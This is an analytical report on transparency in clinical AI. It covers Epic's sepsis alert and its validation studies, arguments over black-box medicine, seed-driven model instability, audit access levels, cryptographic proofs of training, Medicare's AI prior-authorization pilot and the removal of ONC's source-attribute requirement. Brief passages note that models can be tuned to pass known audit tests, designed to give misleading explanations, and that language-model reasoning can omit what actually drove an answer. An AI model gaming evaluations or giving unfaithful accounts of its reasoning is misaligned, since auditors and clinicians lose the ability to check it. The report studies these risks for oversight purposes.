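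Epic had by then revised the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny* (Mohana, 2022) reports that the health news organization STAT obtained documents showing that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis onset and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The new version replaced the formula with decision trees and the billing-code label with the definition of sepsis common in research.

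The revised version performed better than the old one when Wong and colleagues ran both at the same four health systems. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92, and the share of alerts that were right rose from 7–14 percent to 13–26 percent. The new version's AUC was still 0.80–0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The drop was larger in Boston, where Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

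These figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the four-system study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60 percent among the remaining patients means the alert caught about 42 percent of all cases.

Tuttle and colleagues identify a more general problem with the usual method, which judges each stay by a single score. Applying it, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. But a nurse on the ward does not know which eight hours those are, because sepsis has not yet begun. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts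 for each true one rose from six to 24. Muting the alert for eight hours after it fired, as some hospitals do to spare staff repeated alerts, reduced the AUC to 0.53, possibly because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The hospitals in the study used a version of the model that Epic had not adjusted to their patients, so an adjusted model might do better.

More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic's figures in the study by Wong and colleagues.

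None of these studies measured whether the alerts helped patients, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's representative said that with the model, patients with sepsis in MetroHealth's emergency department received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. The Hospitalist (2022) reported on a study of more than 200 emergency patients in which Epic's model made little difference to how soon they received antibiotics. In a randomized trial of a different alert in Thailand, 68 percent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. Accuracy alone may not determine whether an alert speeds up treatment, since staff also need time to act on it and may have learned to ignore it.

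### The argument from reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argues that evidence of this kind, if it is good enough, can justify using a tool that nobody can explain. The argument of London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, can be set out in four premises:

1. Patients need accurate diagnoses and treatments that work. Explanations are valuable mainly as a way of getting them.
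2. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.
3. Evidence that such treatments work is what justifies using them, and careful tests can supply the same kind of evidence about an opaque tool.
4. The most powerful machine learning methods often gain accuracy by giving up explanations.

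London concludes that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. If tests have shown that an opaque tool is reliable for a particular task, a hospital that rejects it for a less accurate but explainable one may harm its patients.

The fourth premise conflicts with Rudin's view that an interpretable model can usually match an opaque one. Epic's two models don't clearly support London over Rudin. The first was a formula that customers could read, and the second, which uses trees and is much harder to follow, was more accurate at all four health systems. But Epic also changed the label, and the hospitals tuned the new model to their own patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using trees. Even if the premise isn't true in general, London's conclusion can hold as long as the opaque tool is better in some cases, and medical imaging probably provides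 them.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a related conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They call their position computational reliabilism, and its reasoning is roughly this:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time.
2. People can have good evidence that a process is reliable without seeing how it works. This evidence can come from tests, from the process's past successes and failures, and from the expertise of the people who built it.
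3. Some opaque medical algorithms have such evidence behind them.

A doctor can therefore be justified in believing the output of such an algorithm without an explanation. Durán and Jongsma do not claim that this justification is enough for acting on the output. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a 90-year-old patient has sepsis, but whether to move the patient to intensive care also depends on what the patient wants and how much the treatment would help. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of these arguments but emphasize the difference between justified belief and justified action, and still see reasons for fear.

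Epic's first model is a hard test for the second premise. A hospital considering it in 2020 could easily have concluded that it was reliable, because it had an experienced developer, favorable results from several health systems and hundreds of hospitals already using it. But wide use is evidence of success only if somebody counts the failures, and nobody outside Epic and its partners had published a count. Durán and Jongsma could fairly answer that the hospital would have had poor evidence of reliability, which doesn't count against reliabilism itself. But then the evidence has to include independent tests on patients like the hospital's own, and those tests have to count only the predictions that came early enough to be useful.

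The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most clinical AI tools have met. Regulators usually expect a new drug to show a benefit in patients, while most of the sepsis alerts in the review had evidence only of accuracy. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital and works the same way whether or not the nurses keep good records, but a sepsis alert depends on how often staff measure lactate and how soon doctors order antibiotics. London's third premise is right about what tests can do, but a hospital can rely on it only for a tool that has been through those tests.

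### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues defend opaque tools by arguing that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A doctor who says that a patient "looked septic" may not know what prompted the thought, and may come up with reasons afterward. Requiring software to reveal its inner workings would therefore hold it to a higher standard than doctors.

This is a good objection to demanding a full account of a neural network's calculations, but it does not show that software needs no explanation. Zerilli and colleagues themselves think that automated decisions should come with the sort of reasons people give one another, which refer to evidence and aims. Language models now produce such reasons fluently, but the experiments with planted hints show that these reasons can leave out what most influenced the answer. People's reasons can too, but a colleague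 can question a doctor over months of shared work and learn when to trust that doctor's judgment.

It is also reasonable to require more evidence for a widely used model than for one doctor's judgment. A doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, but the flaw in Epic's first label reached hundreds of hospitals at once. The extra evidence need not be an explanation, however. The Michigan researchers found the flaw by testing the model against an independent definition of sepsis, and explanations of individual alerts would probably not have exposed it.

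Equal treatment could also mean testing doctors as well as models. Hospitals rarely know what share of sepsis cases their own doctors catch early, and without that figure a model's sensitivity of 60 percent is hard to judge. The Michigan study's count of 183 patients was useful because it compared the model with what clinicians were already doing.

### Changes in place and time

If reliability is to replace explanation, it has to last. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The current version was also weaker at the two health systems that supplied data only from large specialist centers. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in the hospital than when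 patients arrive with it.

Changes in performance over time are harder to measure because a working alert alters the records used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who does not have sepsis. Those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alert then counts as true. An alert may also lead to treatment so early that the patient's organs never fail, which makes a useful alert look false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say it has no standard solution. However, they found that sepsis rates stayed near their earlier levels after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely. In Boston, where staff could not see the scores, Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in performance over five and a half months.

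London and his allies can reply that all this is a reason to keep testing, not to demand explanations, and they are right about explanations of single outputs. But a hospital needs to know the tool's inputs and label to decide what to test. Someone who knows that a model uses antibiotic orders as an input will think to check how well it performs on data from before doctors place those orders. Good results from the usual test would not have suggested this check. Performance results can therefore reduce the need for outcome transparency much more than the need for the other three kinds.

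### Averages and the single patient

Performance results describe groups, while the nurse has to decide about one patient. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 30 percent, and 30 of them have sepsis, so the model is well calibrated for this group. Half of the patients have just had surgery, which can cause a fast pulse and a fever without infection. Of these 50 patients, 5 have sepsis, compared with 25 of the other 50. The true risk is therefore 10 percent after surgery and 50 percent without it, so the model's estimate is too high for the surgical patients and too low for the rest.

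The company could report results separately for surgical patients, but every patient belongs to many other groups. A breakdown by surgery, age, sex and kidney disease would soon leave too few cases in each group to measure performance. Drug trials have the same limitation, and doctors still prescribe based on averages, but they adjust for what they know about the patient, such as an allergy or another medicine. A nurse can treat an alert the same way. A nurse who knows that the patient came out of surgery an hour ago has a reason to discount a score based on a fast pulse, but the nurse has to be able to see what the score is based on.

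This is the best argument for keeping some explanation even when a tool has good results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a tool behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. The experiments with heat maps and written reasoning support only part of this claim, because clinicians often followed wrong advice despite the explanation. A plain display of the values the software used, with their times, is less likely to persuade anyone and would be enough for the nurse in this example.

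How much a hospital loses without an explanation also depends on how the output is used. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations. The sepsis alert only sends a nurse to the bedside, and the nurse will usually learn more from examining the patient than from an explanation of the score. If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, nobody would be there to notice that the patient had just come out of surgery.

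## What each kind lets a clinician or a regulator verify

A nurse who discounts an alert because the patient has just come out of surgery is checking the software against what the nurse can see. Most statements about a clinical AI tool are harder to check. Checking only one of the four kinds of transparency is not enough, because two tools can match in everything that kind discloses and still differ in what another would show.

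### Tools that match on paper

Training on the same data can produce very different models. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) used records of heart attack patients to train models that predict death within 30 days, including a logistic regression with nine parameters and a neural network with 34,381. A clinician or regulator could tell these two models apart from a description of the algorithm, but not from a description of the data. The two types of model often performed about equally well overall, but the neural network's estimate for a particular patient changed much more when the researchers retrained it.

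Identical algorithms can also have different data behind them. Suppose two companies sell the invented sepsis formula with the same four numbers, but one estimated the numbers from 40,000 hospital stays and the other chose them without data. Both tools give every patient the same score, so the results of testing one would apply to both. Until someone runs that test, only an account of the data gives a hospital reason to think that a predicted risk of 45 percent is accurate.

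Two different formulas can produce the same explanations of their outputs. Suppose another company changes the formula so that high lactate counts only in patients over 65. On a geriatric ward where every patient is older than that, the two versions would produce the same scores and explanations for years. If the hospital then extended the alert to all adults, a 30-year-old with high lactate and a fast heart rate would get a risk of 14 percent from the original formula and 5 percent from the changed one, a difference that anyone who had read both formulas could have predicted.

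The same performance figure can come from a single planned run or from the best of several, and only process disclosure lets a clinician or regulator tell which. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Its headline AUC of 0.961 is the best of five training runs, which averaged 0.934 and went as low as 0.916. The paper reports all five and treats the average as the expected performance. A less careful developer could report only the 0.961.

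That leaves tools with the same development history, and researchers have built many sets of these.

### Models that differ only in their random start

Before training a neural network, a program sets some or all of the network's weights to random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. A different seed gives a different finished model, even if the data, the code and every human decision stay the same.

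In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how underspecification affects medical and other models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same sources as the training data. The choice among these models is then arbitrary, and testing on such data cannot show whether it was a good one.

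D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina from the United States and India. The versions differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test of 3,712 images but varied significantly more (p = 0.007) on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on every camera type in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

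A clinic with the new camera could buy either of those two models, and a complete file on the data and development steps would be the same for both, except for the seed if the file included it. Nobody could tell from the seed how the model would handle a new camera.

The same team trained ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than it did overall, so some versions would have looked fairer than others. This evidence is weaker because chance could easily explain the variation for one of the two skin types that stood out, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

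Newer studies have found larger effects. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports that, across four seeds, the model's agreement with the reference grades barely changed on images from its home dataset. On an outside dataset, however, it detected between 16 and 35 percent of the patients who needed referral, depending on the seed. For models that predict death in intensive care, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* found that results varied with the seed about eight times as much on outside data as on home data. Many developers would miss this variation because they don't test on outside data. Only 12 of the 69 studies in the review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* did so.

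Chance in training can also change an individual patient's diagnosis on home data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained a group of 50 models for each of 20 combinations of image type and network design, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 models could be distinguished from the most accurate model in their group. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of model for 1.2 percent of images in the blood cell set and 50 percent in the breast ultrasound set.

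An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees, so the 50 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. "Could not separate" is also a weak finding when test sets are small. In one breast ultrasound set, measured accuracy differed by up to 16 percent between models, and some may really have been worse. Lockfisch and colleagues found that letting several models vote and sending disputed images to an expert partly remedies the instability.

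### What access adds to disclosure

The differences between the kinds of transparency shrink when an outsider gets the tool itself rather than a description of it. With the weights of one of the ten retinal models, a clinic could run the model on photographs from its own camera, measure how well it worked, and make heat maps without the company's help. Access to the weights is a form of algorithmic transparency, but it would also let the clinic produce performance results and explanations.

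An auditor with the training data and the code could retrain the model. If the company recorded the seed and the software versions, retraining should give nearly the same model, which would be good evidence that the stated data and steps produced the original. Developers often don't keep or publish this information. Only 58 percent of the studies in the heart disease review reported fixed seeds. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* acknowledges that its survival results can't be exactly reproduced because the survival models were trained without a fixed seed.

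Retraining with new seeds also shows how much of a patient's result depends on chance. Miller and Blume propose two measures. One is the width of the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the patient's risk estimates across many retrainings. The other is a flip rate, the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether to act. Suppose a company retrains its alert 100 times, and 20 of the models flag a patient while 80 do not. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 20 × 80 = 1,600 disagree, so the flip rate is about 32 percent. In Miller and Blume's experiments, changing only the random elements of training could move a neural network's estimates about as much as drawing a new set of training patients.

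Access to one kind of information does not replace access to the others. A model's weights do not list the patients it was trained on, and a clinic can measure accuracy only on patients whose diagnoses it knows. The training files of the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown that it was trained to predict cost, but not why the company chose cost. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same division for AI systems in general. Under its scheme, an auditor with unrestricted access to a model's inner workings still needs separate documents to evaluate the model's data or development methods.

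An organization that can obtain the model and the data therefore needs fewer statements from the company, because it can partly substitute one kind of transparency for another. A nurse or a patient gets only statements and cannot make that substitution.

| Kind | What a bedside clinician can check | What a hospital committee can check | What a regulator can check | Access needed | What stays on trust |
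|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transparency | Whether this patient belongs to a group the company says it excluded | Whether the stated ages, illnesses and equipment resemble the hospital's own | Whether the training files and data agreements match the stated hospitals, dates and counts | A written description; for the regulator, the files | That the original records were accurate and the files are complete |
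| Algorithmic transparency | The arithmetic behind a score, if the formula is simple | Whether the hospital records the inputs the same way, and how scores respond to changed inputs | Whether the model matches its description, and what its code and weights do | The input list, a way to submit test records, or the code and weights | That the software on the ward is the version somebody examined |
| Process transparency | Almost nothing | Whether version numbers and dates agree with the results it received | Whether protocols, test logs and messages support the stated history | Dated internal records and interviews with staff | Choices nobody wrote down, and the real reasons for them |
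| Outcome transparency | Whether the values displayed match the chart and the patient | Whether explanations change sensibly when staff change the inputs | Whether the explanation agrees with experiments on the model's internal calculations | The display, a way to submit test records, or the weights | For a large network, that the explanation names everything important |
| Performance results | Whether a single alert proved right, often days later | Sensitivity, false alerts and calibration on its own patients | The same measures at several hospitals, and the company's own test data | A working copy of the tool and patients with known diagnoses | That the test's label is sound and that performance will last |

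The regulator's column shows what a regulator could verify if it had the company's files and enough skilled staff. The law determines whether the regulator may demand those files.

### Tests on the hospital's own patients

Local validation requires the least cooperation from the company, because the hospital supplies the patients and the diagnoses. D'Amour and colleagues strengthen the case for it in their work on underspecification, where they conclude that developers cannot expect a model to carry over automatically to a new clinic, even when its training was well suited to the task.

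The hospital needs to repeat its own test whenever the sepsis company retrains its alert, even on the same records. The new version could match the old one on the company's test but behave differently on a particular ward.

A hospital can check more than a model's average performance on recent patients. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, all of which a hospital could run without seeing inside the model. It could break results down by group, such as skin type. It could test the model under changed conditions, such as with images from a new camera. Or it could submit a record twice, changing one detail that shouldn't affect the score, and see whether the score changes.

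They used altered records to study models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 models, using three network designs with five random seeds each, and all performed about equally well on the standard test. Then they shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are.

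Performance fell, by different amounts in different models, although it should have changed very little if the models had learned only about kidneys. Two models that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions, mostly at different moments in patients' stays. The experiment slightly overstates the fault, because kidney function does vary during the day and the deleted tests contained some real medical information. Still, a hospital that takes routine samples in the evening would have good reason to run this experiment before using such a tool.

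A local test still leaves the claim about the 12 hospitals unchecked, and it is uninformative about patients the hospital rarely sees.

### Audits with different levels of access

An auditor can go further than a single hospital, but how much further depends on the company. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see the outputs.
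- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system. A model card is evidence only of what the company wrote. Black-box access is enough to measure the sepsis alert's sensitivity or stress-test it.

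Black-box testing is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the alert gives a score of zero to anyone taking a certain drug, and one patient in 10,000 takes it. If *f* is the share of patients affected and the auditor submits *n* randomly chosen records, the chance of including at least one affected patient is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 3,000 records, that chance is 26 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000 records, and the auditor would still have to notice that a score was wrong. Someone with white-box access could search the decision trees for the drug's name in a few minutes.

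Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test cases in advance can adjust its model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. They also consider black-box explanations of a model's outputs unreliable, in part because a company can design a model to produce misleading ones. These arguments mostly concern large general-purpose systems, which accept an enormous range of inputs. They apply fully to a tool that reads free-text notes, but less to a sepsis alert with 66 inputs.

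Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk that deeper access will leak secrets, which is the usual objection to it. The company can keep the model on its own computers and run the auditor's experiments there, so the auditor can study the weights but not copy them. The auditor can also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules that punish disclosure.

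Deeper audits take longer and require more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest typically takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on black-box access and a limited amount of confidential information. The second adds grey-box access, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. The third involves white-box access over several years and the authority to examine anything of concern. A sepsis alert is a much smaller subject, but a hospital that reads "independently audited" in a brochure should still ask what the auditor was allowed to see.

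### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography may eventually let a company prove some statements about its model without revealing the model or the data. The company first makes a commitment, a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and if the file is later changed, it will no longer match the code. The company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a calculation on the committed file gave the stated result but reveals nothing else about the file.

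The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the ZkAudit system would apply this to training data. The company commits to its dataset and its model weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of a further calculation on the committed files. For the sepsis alert, the auditor could ask how many hospital codes appear in the records and what share of patients each one supplied. Another system in the survey, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under a stated fairness rule while keeping the tree and the data secret. This is promising for sepsis alerts because commercial ones can consist of decision trees.

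Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports generating proofs in under a second that tie a language model to a particular dataset. But proving every step of training still takes too much computation to be practical for these models, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes proving a test result instead. The company commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test passages, so it cannot adapt the model to them. The company then runs the model on the passages and proves the score.

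Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the operations in the benchmark, for passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is shorter than many patients' notes. The proven score measures what the model is trained to improve, not how often a tool finds sepsis.

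A proof about a file cannot show that the file's contents are true. If the company took records from one hospital and labeled them with 12 different codes, ZkAudit would correctly count 12 codes. To prevent this, each hospital would have to sign its own records electronically before handing them over. The hospital that buys the alert would also need assurance that the software on its ward is the committed model. For now, a regulator that wants to count the hospitals will find it easier to inspect the files.

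### Internal records and usage logs

Inspecting records means comparing an organization's public statements with its internal documents. One example concerns Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, which in January 2026 began a pilot in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Doctors there have to request approval in advance for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies use AI to help assess the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that the companies should answer within 72 hours and that a clinician must review every denial.

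The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS for the program's records and sued in March when none arrived. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) lists the records it sought, including contracts, audits and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias and hallucinations (made-up statements). CMS handed over about 1,000 pages, which EFF published in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes them. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October.

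These documents let outsiders check several official statements. Weekly status reports show that many answers took longer than 72 hours, and one request was pending for 83 days. CMS had said it discouraged improper denials by tying the companies' pay to quality scores, but an internal guide shows that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. That is a weak deterrent because the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

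The records also contain process information that a company would be unlikely to include in its marketing material. EFF reports that about a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the system. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

CMS also checked the companies itself. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, and it questioned the denial patterns of Virtix Health, in Washington State. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), by the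 law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS also required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines.

As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. EFF's page on the case lists the released documents but still describes the algorithms and their training data as largely unknown. The records are good evidence about deadlines, payments and a rushed launch, but they do not show whether the AI's assessments were medically right. Checking that would require doctors to judge a sample of requests independently.

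Usage logs can supply part of what is missing, because they record what a tool recommended and what people then did. EFF's complaint gives such figures for Texas, where officials said that 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after human review. Out of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and reviewers approved 22 of those, or 58 percent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) attributes these figures to the released records, but EFF had already cited them in March from Washington Post reporting.

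A reversal rate of 58 percent could mean that the software was often wrong, or that the companies set it to approve only clear cases and pass the rest to human reviewers, which would be a sensible design. A clinician or regulator can use a log to distinguish these explanations only if it records the software's recommendation separately from the final decision, along with the reviewer's reason for any change.

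Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log the alerts their staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. A hospital using the sepsis alert should also log the model's version and, because nurses can be wrong to dismiss an alert, the patient's eventual diagnosis. The log will not include patients who developed sepsis without triggering an alert, so the hospital also has to search its other records for them.

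## What American and European rules require

A regulator can inspect the sepsis company's training files only if the law lets it demand them, and a hospital can insist on a description of the data only if a rule or contract gives it that right. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required software companies to give hospitals such descriptions since January 2025, but the requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The FDA collects information mainly for its own reviews. The European Union's AI Act gives both hospitals and authorities such rights, but its main duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

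### The 31 source attributes

ONC, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for companies, but hospitals must use certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In a 2021 survey, 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of physicians reported having certified software, according to the Federal Register (2025), where the US government publishes its rules. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every American hospital.

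In January 2024, ONC added a condition for predictive tools through the HTI-1 rule. The rule covered models that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. Certified software companies had to let users see, within the software, 31 items of information called source attributes for each such tool the company supplied. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability* explains that FDA-regulated tools were not exempt. The rule also covered tools outside the FDA's authority.

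The 31 items can be sorted by the four kinds of transparency, with separate rows for performance results and intended use.

| Kind | Number | Source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Data transparency | 3 | Rules for including and excluding training data; how well those data represent demographic groups; how relevant they are to the setting of use |
| Algorithmic transparency | 3 | The value the tool produces; the type of output, such as a prediction or a recommendation; whether the inputs include race, sex, age, social circumstances and similar items |
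| Process transparency | 8 | The developer's name and contact details; who funded development; the approach to making the output fair; the approach to reducing bias; how the developer monitors validity; how it monitors fairness; how and how often it updates the tool; how often it corrects problems |
| Outcome transparency | 0 | None |
| Performance results | 11 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source (2 items), on outside data (2) and on local data (2); studies of effects on patients; the setting of the outside test; who ran it; how they ran it; which demographic groups it represented |
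| Intended use | 6 | The intended use; the intended patients; the intended users; the tool's role in the decision; uses and patients to avoid; known risks and limitations |

A few of these placements are debatable. The developer's name and funding source identify who made the choices and who may have had an interest in them, though neither is a development step.

The largest group of items covers performance results. A hospital committee considering the sepsis alert could learn from them whether anyone had tested it on patients from outside the 12 hospitals, and whether it worked equally well for different ethnic groups. Six items cover intended use, which the fourfold division leaves out. No item explains individual outputs, so a nurse could not use them to find out why the alert had flagged a particular patient.

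The list also has gaps that matter for a sepsis alert. It does not expressly require developers to explain how they defined the label. A company could describe the output as "risk of sepsis" whether it had identified past cases from billing codes or from blood cultures and organ failure. That choice misled users of Epic's first model. Developers had to identify only demographic, social and similar inputs, so a company could meet that requirement without mentioning that its model used antibiotic orders.

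HTI-1 did not set a minimum level of performance either. A developer could report that it had no information on external tests, local tests or studies of effects on patients. Such an answer is still useful, because a committee that reads "no external validation" knows what to ask for next. But the rule did not require anyone to check the answers against the developer's files.

The software's users could see the 31 source attributes, but the public, including patients and outside researchers, had no right to. A second part of HTI-1 required companies to analyze and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, and to publish a summary of how they did so.

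### Why ONC removed the requirement

ONC proposed to end both parts in December 2025, in a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the office's own summary, describes the change as fully removing the AI "model card" requirements. (The office was then called ASTP/ONC.)

ONC gives several reasons in the Federal Register proposal. Software developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. ONC had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

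ONC's analysis for HTI-1 also estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. In the proposal, ONC wrote that it understood the expected benefits were not being realized.

This evidence is weak. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, so a ten-year estimate had hardly been tested. To support the claim that clinicians lack time, ONC cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply. The letter was written less than four months after the requirement began. The absence of public evidence is also hard to interpret, because ONC does not describe any attempt to measure how often hospitals used the attributes. A committee that read them and rejected a tool would have had no particular reason to publish its decision.

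ONC's point about unequal treatment is stronger. The requirement applied to companies with certified software but not to the many other companies that sell hospitals similar AI tools. The hypothetical sepsis company could have avoided it by selling its alert as a separate product. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat all such tools alike. The unequal treatment is a good reason for a wider rule, but a weaker reason for leaving hospitals with no information from any of these companies.

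The proposal also had a political basis. In January 2025, an executive order on American leadership in AI told agencies to review actions taken under an earlier, revoked order on safe and trustworthy AI. ONC noted that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order, but it considered many of the attributes' aims the same as that order's.

### The final rule and its critics

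ONC finalized HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back from the proposal, though ONC kept its proposals on the source attributes and the risk management requirement.

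According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The National Coordinator, Tom Keane, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. That figure does not isolate what companies will save by no longer disclosing facts about AI.

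ONC also argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. But more choice helps hospitals only if they can tell the products apart. Two vendors might offer sepsis alerts at the same price, one tested at four outside hospitals and the other at none, and a buyer who did not ask about testing could easily pick the worse one.

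Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. The size of the majority proves little, because people who comment on a proposed rule are not a representative sample. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good argument, because ONC's main complaint concerned what clinicians did during care, and a hospital committee uses the information months earlier, when it decides whether to buy.

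Software makers responded more favorably. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's changes to certification and its decision to postpone proposals on information blocking, which means obstructing the exchange of health records. Its statement does not mention source attributes, although its April 2025 letter called it unacceptable to impose such requirements only on certified software.

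The Federal Register published HTI-5 on October 28, and the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, gives these dates. The report covers whether HHS followed the required procedure and does not independently assess whether the rule will benefit hospitals.

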